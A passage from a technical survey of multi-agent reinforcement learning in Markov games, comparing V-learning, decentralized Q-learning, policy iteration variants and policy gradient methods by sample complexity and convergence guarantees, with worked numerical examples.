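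After a visit to state s, the first player moves V⁺(s) towards r + V⁺(s′) + β. It then updates its action probabilities with a bandit algorithm, a rule for choosing repeatedly among actions when the player sees only the result of the action it took. The loss from an action is H − r − V⁺(s′), the shortfall from the highest possible total. The player divides this loss by the probability it gave the action. For example, if an action with probability 0.1 yields r + V⁺(s′) = 7 when H = 10, the loss is 3 and the player records 30. It records zero for the actions it didn't take, so each action's recorded loss is correct on average. In practice, a small constant is added to the divisor to keep rare actions from producing very large numbers. The new probability of each action is proportional to exp(−cL), where L is the action's average recorded loss and c is a positive number.

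This is a no-regret rule, so its guarantee holds however the opponent behaves, and how quickly it takes effect depends on A but not on B. The player only needs to know how each action has done against the replies that came up, so the joint-action table is unnecessary. The bonus is about √(H⁴A/t), and there are only HS entries to count, so the first player's side requires H⁶SA/ε² episodes. Adding the second player's side gives H⁶S(A + B)/ε². As in optimistic Nash Q-learning, the result is a certified policy that mixes past policies.

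V-learning uses a no-regret rule at each state, but Bai and colleagues give evidence that no polynomial-time learner can have a no-regret guarantee for the whole game. With that guarantee, a player would do nearly as well against any opponent as the best fixed policy in hindsight, and two such players would reach an approximate equilibrium. They show that a polynomial-time learner of this kind would also solve learning parity with noise. In that problem, the solver must find a hidden subset of positions in strings of bits. It sees random strings, each labeled by whether those positions contain an odd number of ones, but some of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers base encryption schemes on the belief that no fast method exists for this problem.

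Even finding a best response to one fixed opponent is this hard if the opponent's policy may depend on history, and this is true in a game with only two states and two actions per player. Learning an equilibrium is easier because the algorithm controls both players, so neither faces an arbitrary opponent. A learner that does face one can aim instead to do about as well as the game's minimax value. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithm whose total shortfall from that value over K episodes grows only like √K when the learner can't see the opponent's actions, though the algorithm doesn't run in polynomial time.

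### Comparing the counts

Every algorithm needs at least about H³S(A + B)/ε² episodes on some game. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) explains why. If the second player has only one action, the game is a single-player problem with A actions, which is known to require H³SA/ε² episodes. Swapping the roles gives H³SB/ε². The larger of these two bounds is at least half of H³S(A + B)/ε².

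The table compares the leading terms, leaving out constants and logarithms. Every entry in the middle two columns should be divided by ε².

| Algorithm | Episodes | With H = 10, S = 100, A = B = 10 | Final policy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | H⁴S²AB | 10¹⁰ | state and step |
| Optimistic Nash value iteration | H³SAB | 10⁷ | state and step |
| Optimistic Nash Q-learning | H⁵SAB | 10⁹ | history |
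| Nash V-learning | H⁶S(A + B) | 2 × 10⁹ | history |
| Lower bound | H³S(A + B) | 2 × 10⁶ | |

In this example, Nash-VI is within a factor of five of the lower bound, and V-learning needs 200 times as many episodes as Nash-VI. The two algorithms need the same number only when AB = H³(A + B). If both players have the same number of actions, this happens at A = B = 2H³, or 2,000 actions each when H = 10. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) cites a later version of V-learning that needs only H⁵S(A + B)/ε² episodes, which lowers the crossover to 2H², or 200 actions each. The omitted constants could change either figure considerably.

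The leading term can also understate Nash-VI's own bound, which includes a second term, H³S²AB/ε, that comes from the H²S/t in the bonus. The leading term is larger only if ε is below 1/S, which is 0.01 here. At ε = 0.1, already a demanding target when totals range up to 10, the leading term is 10⁹ episodes and the second term is 10¹⁰.

### More than two players

Nash-VI extends to general-sum games with any number of players. At each state, it computes a Nash equilibrium, a correlated equilibrium (CE) or a CCE, depending on which one the designer wants. Liu and colleagues prove that all three versions need about

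H⁴S² × (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ) / ε²

episodes, where Aᵢ is player i's number of actions. The count grows with S² because the gap bonus no longer works. Only the CE and CCE versions run in polynomial time. The product of the action counts is the bigger problem. With H = 10, S = 100 and ten players who have ten actions each, the bound is 10¹⁸/ε².

V-learning avoids the product because each player keeps scores only for its own actions. Jin and colleagues prove that it finds a CCE in about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, where A is the largest number of actions that any player has. This comes to 10⁸/ε² in the ten-player example. Finding a CE takes about H⁵SA²/ε² episodes, or 10⁹/ε² in the same example. The extra factor of A arises because players in a CE must not be able to gain by replacing recommended actions, and ensuring this takes a stronger bandit algorithm at each state. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms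 for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves the same counts for a version of V-learning that updates its values in stages.

The drawback is again that the policy depends on the history of play. When there are more than two players, they also need a shared source of random bits so that they all pick the same past episodes. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) notes that they need this source only after training, when they extract the CCE.

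Other algorithms, including one in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023), learn a CCE that depends only on the state and the step number, and their sample counts still don't scale with the product of the players' action counts. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) gives the best known count for learning such a CCE, H⁶S²A/ε² samples. The count for this simpler policy therefore grows with S², while V-learning's grows with S.

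### What remains of the gap

For two-player zero-sum games, Nash-VI's sample complexity has the best possible dependence on H and S but grows with the product of the two players' action counts. V-learning's sample complexity grows with their sum but has two extra factors of H, even in its improved version. Researchers have since closed this gap for learners who get their data in other ways.

*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) assumes a simulator that can produce a transition from any state and joint action. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the paper's algorithm, Q-FTRL, needs about H⁴S(A + B)/ε² simulated transitions, which matches the lower bound for this setting. H³S(A + B)/ε² episodes would contain the same number of transitions. Q-FTRL combines optimism with a no-regret rule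 for each player and uses the players' changing mixed strategies to choose which joint actions to sample. Sampling all joint actions equally would bring back the product AB.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that has a fixed set of past data and can't collect more. In discounted games, its method needs about CS(A + B)/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, which is also optimal. C measures how well the data cover the situations that arise when one player follows the equilibrium and the other deviates. Unlike Nash-VI, which is optimistic, the method is pessimistic because the learner can't explore, so it avoids relying on actions it has little data on.

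Since 2021, algorithms for learners who must explore by playing have improved mostly in memory use and convenience. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* reduces the number of episodes optimistic Q-learning needs from H⁵SAB/ε² to H³SAB/ε², the same as Nash-VI. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, match this count while storing only about HSAB numbers, and their method produces a policy that depends only on the state and step. The method keeps a reference estimate of each state's value and freezes it once it is accurate enough. It can then average the reference values over all past samples, and needs the more recent samples only to estimate the small difference between the current and reference values.

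However, these counts hold only once the learner has played long enough. Li and colleagues compare the thresholds, measured in steps of play. In the example with H = 10, S = 100 and A = B = 10, they are:

| Algorithm | Threshold | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic Nash value iteration | S³ABH⁴ | 10¹² |
| Improved Q-learning (2023) | S⁶A⁴B⁴H²⁸ | 10⁴⁸ |
| Memory-efficient Nash Q-learning (2025) | SABH¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |

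Li and colleagues' threshold grows the most slowly with the number of states, S, and they describe it as the best. But it is lower than Nash-VI's only when S > H³, or more than 1,000 states when H = 10.

None of this changes the leading term. For learning by play, the best known counts are still H³SAB/ε² and H⁵S(A + B)/ε², which in the running example are 5 and 100 times the lower bound. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote that the right dependence on H was unknown. It may be H³, as for a single player, or exploration may inherently require more games when players act simultaneously. They conjecture that with any number of players, the count needs to grow only with the largest number of actions any one player has. V-learning already achieves this, but with the extra factors of H.

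## Can players converge without seeing each other's actions or payoffs?

Nash Q-learning requires every player to see everyone's actions and rewards, and minimax-Q requires the learner to see its opponent's actions. In optimistic Nash value iteration, a single program computes both players' policies. Players that don't share information may see only the state and their own actions and rewards. Independent Q-learning can run on this information alone, but it can fail to reach an equilibrium because the other player's policy keeps changing and because a greedy policy can't randomize, which some equilibria require.

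Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, modified independent Q-learning to deal with both problems and proved that the new version converges in discounted zero-sum games. A player using it doesn't need to know that the game is zero-sum, or even that there is an opponent.

### Decentralized Q-learning

Each player keeps two tables. The first holds a value q(s, a) for each of its own actions, given how the opponent currently behaves. The second holds a value v(s) for each state. In state s, the player chooses action a with probability

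π(a | s) = exp(q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(q(s, a′)/τ), summing over its own actions a′

This is a smoothed best response. The temperature τ sets how strongly the player favours better actions, and as τ approaches zero the rule approaches the greedy one. After receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the player makes two updates:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + (α / π(a | s)) (r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a))

v(s) ← v(s) + β (Σ π(a | s) q(s, a) − v(s)), summing over its own actions a

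Dividing α by the action's probability keeps rarely used actions up to date. An action with probability 0.1 gets an update on only one visit in ten, but its value then moves ten times as far. (The algorithm caps the step at 1.)

Smoothing also lets a table of own-action values represent a mixed strategy. In uneven matching pennies, heads and tails are equally valuable to the matcher at the Nash equilibrium, but smoothing makes their values differ slightly. If both players use τ = 0.1, the matcher's values at the smoothed equilibrium are about 0.29 for heads and 0.35 for tails. The matcher therefore shows heads 35% of the time, close to the Nash equilibrium probability of one third.

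### Why the state values change more slowly

The step size β shrinks faster than α, so the state values eventually change much more slowly than the action values and the policies. We can therefore analyse the two updates one at a time.

On the fast scale, v hardly changes, so the stage game at s has nearly constant payoffs r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′), and the players are in effect playing one matrix game repeatedly. David Leslie and E. J. Collins proved in 2005 that this kind of learning converges in zero-sum matrix games. Once it has nearly converged, a player's average value Σ π(a | s) q(s, a) is close to the minimax value of the stage game, apart from an error due to smoothing.

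On the slow timescale, v(s) therefore moves in small steps towards the minimax value of its stage game. This is an incremental form of Shapley's iteration, which is a contraction, so v approaches the correct values. Neither player solves a linear program to find the minimax value, because they find it through repeated play.

However, each player has its own state values, v₁ and v₂, and the stage games aren't zero-sum until these sum to zero. If both players' action values are accurate, adding the players' average values at s cancels the rewards and leaves γ times the expected v₁ + v₂ at the next state. The slow updates therefore shrink the sum towards zero. Sayin and colleagues account for this and the fast learning together, and prove that the stage games become zero-sum in the limit.

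### The theorem and the simulations

The theorem has two versions, which differ in what they assume about the game.

In the first, some sequence of joint actions must lead from any state to any other with positive probability, and the temperature falls to a fixed level τ above zero. The values then end up within roughly

τ ln(AB) (3 − γ) / (1 − γ)²

of the correct ones, where A and B are the players' numbers of actions. The last factor is 15 when γ = 0.6 and about 20,000 when γ = 0.99, so patient players need a very low temperature.

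In the second version, every state must be reachable from every other no matter what the players do, and the temperature falls to zero. The values then converge to exactly the right ones. Littman's soccer game fails the reachability condition because both players can stand still forever.

In both versions, the guarantee for policies applies to a weighted average of each player's past policies. In the second version, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, and each player can compute its own average without help. The theorem doesn't establish that the players' current policies converge.

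Sayin and colleagues tested both versions on random games with five states, three actions per player and γ = 0.6, with 20 runs each. In the first test, where the final temperature was 0.0002, the estimates settled near the equilibrium values, within the range the theorem allows. In the second, they also approached the equilibrium values, but this test gives little evidence about the effect of a vanishing temperature because the schedule lowers the temperature so slowly. It starts at 0.07 and is still about 0.065 after 100 million visits to a state, and halving it would take more than 10⁹⁸ visits.

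The two timescales also separate slowly. The step sizes at the c-th visit were α = 1/c^0.9 and β = 1/c, so β is still a quarter of α after a million visits. The simulations therefore suggest that, at least in small games, the method works long before the conditions behind the proof really hold.

### Rational and convergent learning

Sayin and colleagues judge their method by two criteria from Bowling and Veloso. A learning rule is *rational* if it reaches a best response whenever the opponent settles on a stationary policy. It is *convergent* if, when all players use it, they can converge only to an equilibrium.

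Minimax-Q converges in zero-sum games but is not rational, because its final values don't depend on how often the opponent uses each action. It therefore only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock. Independent Q-learning is rational but not convergent. It learns to play paper against this opponent, but two such learners may never settle on fixed strategies.

Decentralized Q-learning meets both criteria, but only up to the smoothing error if the temperature stays above zero. Its action values average over the opponent's actions, so the player learns a best response if the opponent settles on a fixed policy. The proof requires the opponent's final policy to give every action a positive probability.

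Neither criterion covers an opponent who keeps adapting. Minimax-Q's final policy has a guarantee against such an opponent, which a player loses by switching to decentralized Q-learning.

### How fast is it?

The 2021 theorem gives no convergence rate. In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) analysed a related method that also combines smoothed best responses with slow value updates. After about 1/ε² samples, its error falls to ε plus a bias from the smoothing, which more samples don't remove.

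Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, bounds the exploitability of the policies that the players are using at each moment, with no such bias. After t steps, the players' possible gains sum to at most about

(A + B) (L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − γ)^(9/4) t^(1/4))

where L is a limit on the expected time to get from any state to any other, whatever stationary policies the players use. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. Under the earlier guarantees that Zhang lists for current policies, it took at least 256 times as many.

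The improvement comes from separating two tasks of the state values. In an algorithm that Cai and co-authors published in 2023, the same state values must average out noise, which requires quick updates, and keep the stage games steady, which requires slow ones. Zhang's algorithm uses a quick moving average for the first task and a separate set of values, which define the stage games, for the second. These separate values change only after the players have visited every state, and by a limited amount each time. Zhang's algorithm is also rational.

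The power of t in the bound can't be improved. *The Harder Path* proves that in zero-sum games, the current policies of players who see only their own payoffs can't be guaranteed to improve faster than t^(−1/4), though averages of past policies can improve at a rate of t^(−1/2). The other factors still make the bound large. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of steps by a billion. L must also be finite, which again rules out a game like soccer where both players can stand still.

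### Teams and other games with deterministic equilibria

Arslan and Yüksel (2017), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, had earlier solved the problem of shifting opponents differently, by dividing play into long phases. During a phase, each player keeps one deterministic policy, apart from occasional random actions, and runs ordinary Q-learning on its own actions. Because the others' behaviour is fixed, each player faces a single-player problem and learns its best response. At the end of the phase, a player whose policy isn't close to a best response switches to one that is, but with some fixed probability it keeps the old policy.

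This inertia helps players coordinate. Suppose two players earn a point only if they choose the same action, and they currently choose different ones. If both always switched, they would never match. If each switches with probability 1/2 after a phase, there is a 1/2 chance that exactly one of them switches, and then they match.

The method converges in weakly acyclic games, where players starting from any deterministic joint policy can reach an equilibrium by switching one at a time, each to a best response that improves its result. The main example is teams, in which all players have the same rewards, but players' interests can also conflict. Chicken is weakly acyclic, for example, because after a crash either driver can improve by swerving, which gives an equilibrium. Matching pennies and the NoSDE games are not weakly acyclic because they have no deterministic equilibrium.

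If the phases are long enough, the players are at an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired. If the phases also grow quickly enough, the policies converge with probability 1. The rate of random actions must be below a limit that depends on the game, which the players don't know.

Arslan and Yüksel tested the method on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whose state is a noisy signal of whether both players cooperated in the previous round. The game has two equilibria. In one, each player cooperates only if the signal indicates that both cooperated, and in the other, both always defect. They also ran an idealised version of the method in parallel, in which players know their exact best responses.

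| Steps per phase | Share of policy updates at an equilibrium | Share at the same policies as the idealised version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 69% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

With 1,000 steps per phase, the learners were almost always at an equilibrium, but about 30% of the time it differed from the one the idealised players had reached. Phases of this length were long enough for the learners to find an equilibrium, but estimation errors still affected which one they found.

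Sayin and colleagues object that the phases are a form of coordination, since all players must keep their strategies fixed at the same time. Later researchers have relaxed this requirement. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* presents a single learning rule that works for both zero-sum and team games when players see only their own payoffs.

### Which equilibrium do the players reach?

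Even a team can settle on a poor equilibrium. In the cooperation game used to test Bayesian Ultra-Q, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose action 2 and lose 3, although each would earn 1 if both chose action 1.

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) shows that how fast players change their policies can affect which equilibrium they reach. The algorithm keeps Arslan and Yüksel's phases, but after each phase a player moves the Q-values that determine its actions a fraction α of the way towards the newly learned ones, instead of jumping to its new best response. The player also learns the value of a policy that will keep exploring, using Expected SARSA, which averages over the values of the next actions where Q-learning takes the maximum.

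The second change removes the limit on how often players act randomly. In weakly acyclic games, if the phases are long enough, players reach with high probability an equilibrium among players who all explore at a fixed rate. This isn't quite a Nash equilibrium, since a player could usually gain by ceasing to explore.

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players remember only whether both cooperated in the last round shows the effect of α. One player starts by always defecting, and the other starts with Grim Trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Each player's best response is to copy the other, so the first to switch determines which strategy both end up using. With full jumps, each is equally likely to switch first. With small steps, a player tends to switch sooner if copying the other is worth more to it. If switching is worth three times as much to the defector as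 to the Grim Trigger player, and the initial differences in Q-values are uniformly distributed, both end up using Grim Trigger with probability 5/6.

Starting from random Q-values, full jumps lead to Grim Trigger a quarter of the time in games that have both equilibria. With partial steps, Martucci and colleagues prove only that this share lies between 1/16 and 3/4. In one simulated setting, the share rose to about 60%, but with some other payoffs, small steps make defection more likely. The simulations used exact best-response values, so they don't show how much sampling noise would obscure the effect.

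If players can communicate a little, they may be able to choose which equilibrium they reach. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026), each player sends one random bit per round, signalling whether it is content, to steer everyone towards an equilibrium a designer prefers.

### General-sum games

Felix Höfer and H. Mete Soner's *Decentralized bandit learning of Markov perfect equilibria* (2026) goes beyond zero-sum games and teams. According to Martucci and colleagues, it proves that players who see only the state and their own rewards converge with probability 1 in strongly monotone general-sum Markov games with continuous actions.

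For a one-shot game, the standard definition uses the slope gᵢ(x) of player i's payoff as it changes its own action xᵢ. The game is strongly monotone if, for some c > 0 and any two joint actions x and y,

Σ (gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)) (xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ −c Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)², summing over players i

For example, suppose two firms choose quantities x₁ and x₂, and firm i earns xᵢ(1 − x₁ − x₂), so their interests are neither completely opposed nor identical. The condition holds with c = 1, because when a firm raises its output, its own slope falls faster than its rival's.

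Strong monotonicity rules out multiple equilibria. If x and y are both equilibria, no player can gain from a small change in its own action at either one, so the left side of the inequality is at least zero. The right side is negative unless x = y, so x and y must be the same.

The condition also excludes every matrix game with mixed strategies. A player's expected payoff in these games is linear in its own probabilities, so if only that player changes its strategy, the payoff's slope stays the same and the condition's left side is zero. Höfer and Soner's theorem makes progress on general-sum games, but it doesn't help with the finite games for which Nash Q-learning was designed.

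Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, aim only for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in finite general-sum games. Each player follows a no-regret rule using its own feedback. In a game with H steps, the error after T episodes shrinks like T^(−3/(3H+1)), so halving the error when H = 10 takes about 1,300 times as many episodes.

Discounting helps because players can ignore everything after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The number of episodes then grows roughly like 1/ε raised to a multiple of log(1/ε), which is faster than any polynomial in 1/ε but slower than an exponential.

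Independent learners who play T episodes produce a mixture of T joint policies, in each of which the players randomise separately. Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time method can always compute a sufficiently accurate CCE of this form with polynomially many policies. The result assumes "ETH for PPAD", the conjecture that the search problem that defines PPAD takes nearly exponential time to solve.

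V-learning finds a CCE in a polynomial number of episodes. That does not contradict this result, because its players need shared random bits to use the finished policy.

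## How do the guarantees of policy-based methods compare?

Policy-based methods store each player's action probabilities and change them directly. The oldest ones solve zero-sum games with known rewards and transitions, as an alternative to Shapley's value iteration. Value iteration always converges because each round is a contraction, but each round extends the lookahead by only one step, so it needs many rounds when γ is near 1. Policy iteration instead calculates the return the players would get if they followed a policy forever.

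### Policy iteration, safe and fast

For a single player, policy iteration alternates between finding the greedy policy for the current values and replacing those values with that policy's expected returns. Computing the returns means solving a system of linear equations, one per state. There are two ways to extend this method to a zero-sum game.

Hoffman and Karp's 1966 method is the safe one. It solves the stage games but keeps only the first player's mixed strategies. It then computes the opponent's best response to them and replaces the values with what the first player earns against that response. The new values are therefore what the first player's policy guarantees. A round of value iteration can't lower these values, because the first player could keep its current mixed strategies. The next policy guarantees at least the values this round produces, so the guaranteed values rise until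 they reach the minimax values, at least as quickly as value iteration would from the same start. However, finding the best response requires solving a whole single-player decision problem in every round.

The fast way, which Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed in 1969, holds both players' mixtures fixed and calculates the payoff they produce. This again takes only one linear equation per state. On the one-state game from the earlier value iteration example, whose value is about 0.5616, two rounds of the fast method leave an error of about 0.000002, compared with 0.006 for two rounds of value iteration.

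But the fast method can cycle forever. Consider another game with one state and γ = 0.75:

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays top** | 3, and play continues | 6, and play continues with probability 1/3 |
| **Player plays bottom** | 2, and play continues | 1, and play continues |

At equilibrium the player chooses top and the opponent chooses right, which is worth 8 to the player. Starting from zero, the fast method never finds this pair:

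| Current value | Equilibrium of the stage game | What this pair earns if kept forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | top, left | 12 |
| 12 | bottom, right | 4 |
| 4 | top, left | 12 |

Hoffman and Karp's method also starts with top, but it then calculates that the opponent can limit this policy to 8 by playing right, so it finds the answer in one round.

The fast method is a form of Newton's method, which follows a function's slope to find where the function is zero. Here the function is the residual, the change that one round of value iteration would make. Plotted against the current value, the residual consists of three straight pieces that meet at 6 and 10. A step from the piece below 6 lands at 12, a step from the piece above 10 lands at 4, and only a step from the middle piece lands at 8, where the residual is zero. In a single-player problem, the maximum over actions makes the curve bend in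 only one direction, so Newton's method can't keep overshooting. In a game, the opponent's minimum adds bends in the other direction, which makes repeated overshooting possible.

### A repair that also failed

In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski proposed shortening the step whenever it doesn't reduce the sum of squared residuals enough. In the example, their method would reject the jump from 12 to 4, try half the distance, and land on 8. They published a proof that the method always converges.

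Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, give a counterexample with three states in which only the opponent has a choice. From the first state, the opponent can move to a state where the first player's reward is 1/2 at every time step or to one where it is -1/2. The immediate reward is the same either way, so the two moves tie when all the values start at zero. If the algorithm breaks the tie the wrong way, every step towards the resulting values increases the sum of squared residuals, however short the step, so the algorithm keeps shortening its step forever. The 1991 proof had assumed that a short enough step always reduces this sum, which can fail where the residual has a kink.

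Their replacement, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration (RCPI), makes the same fast calculation but accepts the result only if the largest residual has shrunk to at most γ times its old size. Otherwise, depending on a setting, it either improves the rejected values with a few rounds of value iteration until they pass the test, or discards them and applies one round of value iteration to the old values. Every round therefore guarantees at least as much progress as a round of value iteration. In the cycling game, RCPI with the second setting accepts the jump from 0 to 12, rejects the jump from 12 to 4, moves to 10 instead, and reaches 8 within two more rounds.

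The median running times in seconds on random Markov games were:

| Method | Small games | Large games |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253.0 |
| Hoffman–Karp | 0.5 | too slow to include |
| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Filar–Tolwinski | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| RCPI | 0.3 | 2.3 |

RCPI was about 110 times as fast as value iteration on the large games, which had 200 to 1,000 states and discount factors up to 0.999, where value iteration performs worst. It was no faster than the two methods without a guarantee, and neither of them seems to have had trouble on the random games. The guarantee mattered in a set of inventory problems where an adversary chooses the transition probabilities within limits, because Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method got stuck in a cycle on some of them.

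According to *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023), Van der Wal reported in 1978 that the fast method beats value iteration in practice. Researchers took almost half a century to find a method that is as fast and has a correct proof, and the result still applies only when the rewards and transitions are known.

### Why gradient steps go round in circles

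Policy gradient methods adjust a player's action probabilities in small steps, in the direction that increases its expected total reward. A player who doesn't know the game can estimate this direction from play. If a step makes some probabilities negative or their sum different from one, the method moves to the nearest valid probabilities, which is called projection.

In ordinary matching pennies, let the matcher show heads with probability 1/2 + u and the opponent with probability 1/2 + w. The matcher's expected payoff is then 4uw. Its slope is 4w for the matcher and −4u for the opponent, who wants the payoff to be low. If both take a step of size η at the same time,

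u ← u + 4ηw

w ← w − 4ηu

Squaring and adding the two lines shows that u² + w² grows by a factor of 1 + 16η² at every step. The players therefore spiral away from the equilibrium, although they would circle it at a constant distance if the steps were vanishingly small. At η = 0.05, the distance grows by 2% per step, so it doubles about every 35 steps until the players reach the edge, where one of them always shows the same side.

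The cause is that each player responds to where the other was. Researchers have found several remedies.

With **optimistic gradients**, each player predicts that its next gradient will resemble its latest one and acts on that prediction in advance. Away from the edges of the strategy space, each update equals twice the latest gradient step minus the previous one. At η = 0.05, the distance to the equilibrium now shrinks by about 2% per step.

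**Entropy regularization** gives each player a bonus of τ times the entropy of its mixture, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. Near the centre of matching pennies, the bonus adds −4τu to the matcher's slope and −4τw to the opponent's, which pulls both inwards. With τ = 0.2 and the same η, plain gradient steps also shrink the distance by about 2% per step. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) notes that regularized methods converge quickly in matrix games even without optimism, if their steps are smaller.

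The bonus also shifts the equilibrium, as smoothing does in decentralized Q-learning. One way to remove this bias is to penalise distance from a reference policy, solve the regularized game, make the solution the new reference, and repeat. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that a method of this kind, Regularized Nash Dynamics, provably converges to a Nash equilibrium. It also reports that Magnetic Mirror Descent, which keeps its reference fixed, is guaranteed to converge only to a smoothed equilibrium and stays somewhat exploitable.

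**Unequal step sizes.** Suppose the opponent takes much larger steps than the matcher. Whenever the matcher shows heads more than half the time, the opponent soon switches to tails, and the matcher's slope then points back towards tails. The matcher's probability of heads therefore stays near 1/2, in a band that narrows as the difference in step sizes grows. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, used unequal step sizes to prove the first finite-sample guarantee for independent policy gradient in zero-sum Markov games, and showed that the difference is necessary. However, only the slower player ends up with a minimax policy, and in matching pennies the faster one keeps swinging between heads and tails. Independent players would also have to agree on which of them takes the smaller steps.

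### Win or learn fast

Bowling and Veloso's WoLF ("win or learn fast") is a version of policy hill climbing, one of the opponents Tesauro used to test Hyper-Q. Each player changes its own step size during play, taking small steps while winning and large ones while losing. A player counts as winning if its current policy has a higher expected value, according to its own Q-values, than the average of its past policies.

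In matching pennies, the average policy is close to the even mixture, which earns zero, so the matcher is winning whenever 4uw is positive. Suppose the players' steps are tiny, but a losing player's steps are four times as large as a winning player's. Each quarter of the circle then becomes a quarter of an ellipse. If the matcher starts at u = 0.1 with w = 0, the opponent begins to drift towards tails. The opponent is winning, so it moves slowly, while the matcher moves quickly back to the centre. When u reaches zero, w is only −0.05, so the distance from the centre has halved. The players then exchange roles, and the distance halves again. After one full turn, it is a sixteenth of what it was.

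Under WoLF, a losing player should learn quickly because its current policy is a bad response to the opponent's, and a winning player should learn slowly because the opponent is about to adapt. For Markov games, though, Bowling and Veloso supported WoLF only with experiments.

### How fast, and which policy converges?

A Markov game adds a difficulty because the stage game at one state depends on how everyone plays at later states, so if all policies change quickly, every stage game changes too. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, run optimistic gradient steps at every state but define the stage games with separate state values that change more and more slowly. Decentralized Q-learning slows down its state values for the same reason.

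Wei and colleagues proved that, with this method, the exploitability of the policies in use, averaged over T rounds, falls roughly like T^(−1/2), and the squared distance between the last policies and the nearest equilibrium falls like 1/T. Both players converge using the same rule. But the theorem requires a very small step size η, at most about 0.00000014 with five states and γ = 0.9.

Later methods have better rates. *Near-Optimal Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov games* (2023) lists T^(−5/6) for an optimistic method from 2022 and 1/T for two others. One of these two guarantees 1/T for the last policies, and the other guarantees it for averaged policies. Halving the error takes twice as many rounds at 1/T and four times as many at T^(−1/2).

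The difference between last and averaged policies matters more in Markov games than in matrix games. In a zero-sum matrix game, players whose policies circle the equilibrium can use the average of their past mixtures. In a Markov game, averaging policies state by state can lower the payoff. Suppose a player earns a point only by choosing correctly in two states in a row. One policy is right in both states and earns 1, and another is wrong in both and earns 0. Choosing one of them at random and sticking to it earns 1/2 on average, but averaging their probabilities in each state earns only 1/4. Averaging works if the method first makes the stage games nearly constant, as decentralized Q-learning does, or if the players use a history-dependent mixture, as in V-learning.

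Whether the average policy or the current policy converges faster depends on what the players can see. In matrix games with exact gradients, *The Harder Path* notes, the exploitability of optimistic mirror descent falls like 1/T for the average policy but exponentially for the current one. If players see only their own payoffs, the average policy converges faster. Its best possible rate is then t^(−1/2). For the current policy, the best possible rate is t^(−1/4) if the guarantee must hold with high probability and, according to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback…* (2026), t^(−1/3) for the expected error. The order may reverse because a player has to keep trying bad actions to learn about them, which makes its current policy worse, and because the noise in that policy is not averaged out.

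Zhang's algorithm, which reaches the t^(−1/4) rate in Markov games, is a regularized policy method. It uses a log barrier instead of entropy, which is a penalty that rises without limit as any probability approaches zero, and it relaxes this penalty more slowly when its value estimates lag behind. According to Zhang, Wei and colleagues' method achieves a rate of t^(−1/8) when players see only their own payoffs.

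### General-sum games with a potential

One clear advantage of policy gradient in general-sum games is that its stationary points are exactly the Nash equilibria if the starting distribution gives every state a positive probability. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) proves this for a class that includes all discounted Markov games. The result follows from a property called gradient domination, which means that a player's gain from its best deviation is at most a constant times the gain predicted by its gradient. A player therefore can't be stuck at a policy that a large change would improve but no small change would. Policy gradient doesn't need an equilibrium selector, but it remains uncertain whether the players' policies ever converge.

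They do in Markov potential games. In such a game there is a single function Φ of everyone's policies, and whenever one player changes its policy, its own expected total changes by exactly as much as Φ. Teams with a shared reward are the simplest case, with Φ equal to the common total. Chicken also has a potential:

| | Second driver stays | Second driver leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver stays** | −1 | 1 |
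| **First driver leaves** | 1 | 0 |

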